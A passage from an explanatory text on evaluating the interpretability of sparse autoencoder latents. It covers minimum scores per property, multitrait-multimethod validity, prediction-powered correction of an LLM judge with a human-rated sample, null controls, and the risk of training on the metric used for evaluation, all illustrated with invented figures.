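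When scores are summed, a high score on one property can make up for a zero on another. Suppose a latent scores 1.0 for its strong activations, 0.9 for its weak ones, 0.9 for predictions on new text and 0 for its effect on the output. Its average is 0.70, the same as for a latent that scores 0.70 on everything, but only the second latent can be used to steer the model. Each property that the intended use requires should therefore have its own minimum score, and the average should rank only the latents that meet those minimums.

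The evidence for formulas comes from forecasts about patients, students and prisoners, so applying it to latents is an extrapolation. Researchers could test this extrapolation with little effort for the prediction claim. Raters would score five properties of each of 200 latents and also give an overall verdict. The researchers would then compare how well a formula based on the five scores and the overall verdict each predicted the names' performance on new inputs. Fitting weights to five properties takes 75 to 100 latents by Dawes's rule of thumb, so at least 100 would remain for testing the formula.

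Even a good formula can use only what the raters recorded. If the rubric for the invented recipe latent covers only how well each passage fits "baking", no weighting of the ratings will show that the latent responds to "until", so a person still has to notice that word.

### Agreement between unlike methods

When there is no ground truth to check an interpretation against, researchers often rely on agreement between methods. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods are more different. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, place reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, while validity is agreement between methods as different as possible. Agreement between two people who read the same top-activating examples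 is close to the reliability end, while agreement between a reader's prediction and the result of an intervention is much nearer the validity end.

Campbell and Fiske call agreement between different methods convergent validity. They also require discriminant validity, which means that a measurement should not correlate too highly with measurements of something else. Their reason is that every score partly reflects the method that produced it. To separate the trait from the method, a researcher measures several traits by each of several methods and tabulates all the correlations. The table should meet four conditions:

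- Measurements of the same trait by different methods have a correlation well above zero.
- This correlation is higher than the one between different traits measured by different methods.
- It is also higher than the one between different traits measured by the same method.
- The traits are related to each other in much the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses.

Real measurements often fail the third condition. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In an experiment on animals' drives, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel. This was about as high as the correlations between repeated wheel tests of the same drive (0.83 and 0.92), so the wheel hardly distinguished hunger from thirst.

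Latents can take the place of traits in this scheme. Suppose latent A is the one that responds to "until" in instructions, latent B responds to oven temperatures, and the top examples of both come from bread recipes. A person and a language model each read these examples, then predict how active each latent is on the same 200 new passages. The correlations below are invented.

| Predictions compared | Correlation |
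|---|---|
| Latent A: person and language model | 0.65 |
| Latent B: person and language model | 0.62 |
| Person on A, language model on B | 0.60 |
| Person on B, language model on A | 0.63 |
| Person on A, person on B | 0.70 |
| Language model on A, language model on B | 0.74 |

The first two rows alone would be good evidence of convergence. The other rows show that both readers made nearly the same predictions for the two latents, presumably because they took both to be about baking. That overlap is correct if the latents' real activations have a correlation of 0.7, but if the correlation is 0.1, the names leave out whatever distinguishes A from B. Shuffling explanations among latents tests discriminant validity in a similar way, since an explanation of A should predict A's activations better than B's.

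Researchers can apply the same reasoning to the scores themselves. Fuzzing and simulation scores agreed fairly well in the study by Paulo and colleagues, but both depended on the same explanations, so some of that agreement may reflect the quality of the explanations rather than any property of the latents. For topic models, NPMI tends to rise as fewer raters know a topic's words. This is a failure of discriminant validity, because a measure of coherence should not be higher for obscure vocabulary.

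Pairs of methods are most useful when their weaknesses differ. Any reader of top-activating examples can mistake a theme that comes only from one text collection for the latent's meaning, but checking a second collection will usually reveal the error. An intervention can produce an effect through a pathway the model does not normally use. Testing a reader's predictions on unedited text avoids this problem. If both methods accept and reject the same latents, a shared mistake is less likely to explain their agreement.

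Campbell and Fiske note that independence is a matter of degree, and that in practice researchers can hope only for evidence of relative validity, meaning agreement on a particular trait beyond what the methods' shared features would produce. Psychologists still use their approach, which Marsh and colleagues (2026) describe as highly cited.

### Correcting an automated judge with a human sample

People cannot rate every latent in a large SAE, but they can rate some, measure how far an automated judge's ratings differ from theirs, and use the difference to correct the judge's overall result. Angelopoulos and co-authors introduced a method for this, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method uses predictions for a large dataset to gain precision, and a smaller dataset with known answers to remove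 the predictions' bias.

In an invented example, a language model applies a rubric to 10,000 latents and passes 62% of them. People apply the same rubric to 200 of these latents, chosen at random.

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 94 | 26 | 120 |
| Judge fails | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The judge passes 60% of this sample and people pass 50%, so the judge is too generous by ten percentage points. Write J for the judge's verdict and Y for the human one, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The corrected estimate is

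(average of J over all 10,000) + (average of Y − J over the 200)

which is 0.62 + (6 − 26)/200, or 0.52.

Starting with the human sample gives the same result. People passed 50% of the sample. The judge passed 60% of it, compared with 62% overall, which suggests that the sample contained slightly fewer good latents than usual. Adding this two-point difference to the 50% gives 52%.

The margin of error depends mainly on how much Y − J varies. It is 1 or −1 for the 32 latents on which people and the judge disagree and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 32/200 − 0.10², or 0.15. The variance of the judge's verdicts over all the latents is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.236. The standard error is

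√(0.15/200 + 0.236/10,000) = 0.028

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 5.5 percentage points. For the human sample alone, the variance is 0.25 and the margin is about 7 points. People would have to rate about 323 latents to match the precision of the combined estimate, so the judge has saved them roughly 120 ratings. Its own 62% would have a margin of about one point, which looks impressively precise but measures only sampling error and ignores the judge's bias.

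Song and colleagues show that when people label only a small share of the data, the method helps only if Y − J varies less than Y does. In the example, people and the judge must disagree on fewer than about 26% of latents. Suppose they disagreed on 84 of the 200, with the judge alone passing 52 and people alone passing 32. The estimate would still be 52%, but its margin would be about 8.9 points, wider than the margin from the human labels alone.

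Refinements of the method avoid this loss. One multiplies the two-point adjustment by a number λ, which is closer to 0 for a less informative judge. For the first judge, the best λ is about 0.7, and the margin shrinks to 5.0 points. For the second judge, the best λ is about 0.17, and the margin is 6.8 points, just below the 7 from people alone.

### What the correction assumes

Song and colleagues list three assumptions of the basic method. Applied to latents, they are:

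- The latents that people rate are a random sample of the latents in the estimate.
- Nobody used those latents to train the judge.
- The judge has the information it needs to give a verdict on every latent, including the ones that people did not rate.

The first assumption fails if raters skip latents that look confusing, which makes both the human pass rate and the corrected estimate too high. Song and colleagues found that when the chance of an answer being missing depends on the answer itself, every method they tried gave biased results, including the one that used only the known answers. If researchers leave out rarely active latents, as Bricken and colleagues did, the estimate can still be correct, but only for the latents that remain.

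The second assumption matters because a judge makes fewer mistakes on examples it has learned from. Song and colleagues demonstrated this with house prices and predictions from satellite images. When they used the same houses to train the predictor and to correct it, which they call double-dipping, the confidence intervals were too narrow and missed the true value too often. The same problem can arise without any training, if someone rewrites a language model's prompt until the model's judgements match people's on 200 latents and then uses those 200 for the correction.

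The method also estimates human verdicts, so the 52% is the estimated share of the 10,000 latents that people would pass if they rated them all with this rubric. If people and the judge both accept "baking" for the recipe latent, Y − J is zero and no correction is made for that latent.

A corrected total also doesn't show which latents to trust. People agreed with 94 of the judge's 120 passes, so a latent the judge passes has about a 78% chance of passing with people too. Someone who plans to monitor a model with ten latents the judge passed can expect people to reject about two of them, even though the estimate for the whole SAE is sound.

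### A combined procedure

The following procedure joins these methods to the controls from earlier experiments, using the same invented SAE.

1. **Fix the criterion.** The researchers write down which claim they are testing, the properties to rate, the minimum for each, the formula and the text collections. They try the rubric on about 20 latents that they will not use again.
2. **Sample at random and by score.** They draw 200 latents at random to estimate the pass rate. They also draw 60 by the judge's score, with 20 from the top, 20 from near the pass mark and 20 from the bottom, to look for faults in the judge.
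3. **Hide the source.** Raters do not see the judge's score, or which SAE, layer or sample a latent comes from.
4. **Mix in null controls.** The raters also receive 60 items that should fail, such as random directions and latents with shuffled explanations. If the claim is that training produced the latents, the researchers add latents from a randomised copy of the network and compare pass rates.
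5. **Write predictions first.** Each rater studies a latent, writes a description and predicts which of 20 new passages will activate it. Some of the passages are near misses. Only then does the rater see the real activations and score the properties in the rubric.
6. **Read every disagreement.** The researchers compare the human verdicts with the judge's and find out why they differ.
7. **Revise the metric and test it on fresh latents.** They also run the stability check on the new version, because a metric that changes with each draw of passages cannot agree with anybody consistently.

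The two samples in step 2 serve different purposes, and combining them would bias the estimate. If people passed 54 of 60 latents picked for their high scores, adding those 60 to the random sample would raise the human pass rate from 50% to 59%. Researchers can include latents chosen by score only if they weight each one to account for how likely it was to be chosen.

The estimate also depends on how often raters pass the null controls. Suppose they pass 12 of the 60, or 20%. If uninterpretable latents pass equally often, and 95% of interpretable ones pass, the correction for false passes used earlier for neurons lowers the estimate from 52% to (0.52 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or 43%. With only 60 controls, the 95% confidence interval for the false-pass rate runs from about 12% to 32%, so the corrected estimate could be anywhere from 48% down to 32%. This adds at least as much uncertainty as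 the human sample does, so a team with money for more ratings should consider spending some of it on controls.

### Reading the disagreements

With 200 latents and 84% agreement, there are 32 disagreements to read, which is a few hours' work. Someone who did not make the original ratings should read them, without knowing which verdicts came from people and which from the judge. Otherwise the reader may side with the people out of habit.

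Some disagreements will come from faults in the judge. For example, 15 of the 26 latents that only the judge passed might respond to a single word, and the judge might have accepted descriptions that were much too broad. Researchers could not have learned this from the overall figure of ten percentage points. Other disagreements will come from faults in the ratings, as when raters do not know a technical term. In the rest, the rubric may be unclear, for instance about whether a neuron for the Titanic may also respond to other ships. The researchers should settle such cases in the next version of the rubric rather than change the rules for latents they have already seen.

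The original human verdicts should stay in the estimate even if the second reading shows that some were wrong. The second reader checks only the 32 disagreements, so correcting those would leave any mistakes among the 168 agreements in place and make the judge look better or worse than it is. Also reading a random 30 of the agreements gives some idea of how many mistakes people and the judge share. The null controls help to reveal these shared mistakes, because people and the judge are clearly both wrong when they pass a latent that has the wrong explanation.

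A revised metric nearly always looks better on the latents that prompted the revision. The crude index in Meehl's book did worse on new cases, and so will a judge whose prompt was rewritten to fix 20 of the 32 disagreements. Its agreement with people rises from 84% to 94% on the original latents, but it might be 87% on 200 fresh ones. That figure has a margin of error of nearly five points, so the rewrite could easily have made no improvement. Running the old and new versions on the same fresh latents gives a more precise comparison, because only the latents on which the two versions differ affect the result.

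### Why a training metric should not be the judge

A metric that agrees well with people may stop agreeing with them once SAEs are trained to score highly on it, because training can raise a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure.

Even choosing between finished SAEs by their scores causes a mild form of the problem. Suppose that a metric equals an SAE's true quality plus an unrelated error, and that each has a standard deviation of 1. A researcher who tries 100 settings and keeps the one with the highest score should expect that score to be about 3.5 above average. About 1.8 of this is quality, and the rest is error. A second metric with unrelated errors would be expected to score the same SAE about 1.8 above average. Hoyle and colleagues followed this logic when they picked each topic model's settings by NPMI but compared the chosen models by people's answers.

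Training on a score can do more damage than selecting by it, since training can create errors that were not there before. Suppose a team rewards an SAE for high detection scores. Latents that respond to a single word are easy to explain and predict, so training could raise the average score by producing more of them and fewer latents for complicated themes. The metric might have agreed closely with people on SAEs trained without this reward, where single-word latents were only part of the mix. Heap and colleagues found many such latents in untrained networks, so the higher score would not be evidence that the SAE had found more of what the model learned.

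Something similar may already have happened to the explanations that Puri and colleagues examined, which came from a model trained for high simulation scores. The neurons with the best scores did not do consistently better on other measures, a mismatch that simulation scores alone would not have revealed. The study does not show that the training caused this mismatch.

The final evaluation should therefore be substantially different from the training metric. Two scores that use the same scorer, passages and explanations share many of their errors, so training on one will tend to inflate the other. An intervention on the model, or people's predictions on a new text collection, would be a better check on an SAE trained for detection.

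Human judgements can become less reliable as evidence in the same way. If a team shows raters each new version of its SAE and keeps the versions they prefer, the design gradually comes to reflect the raters' blind spots. The team can limit this by setting aside some passages, and preferably some raters, until it has finished making design choices.
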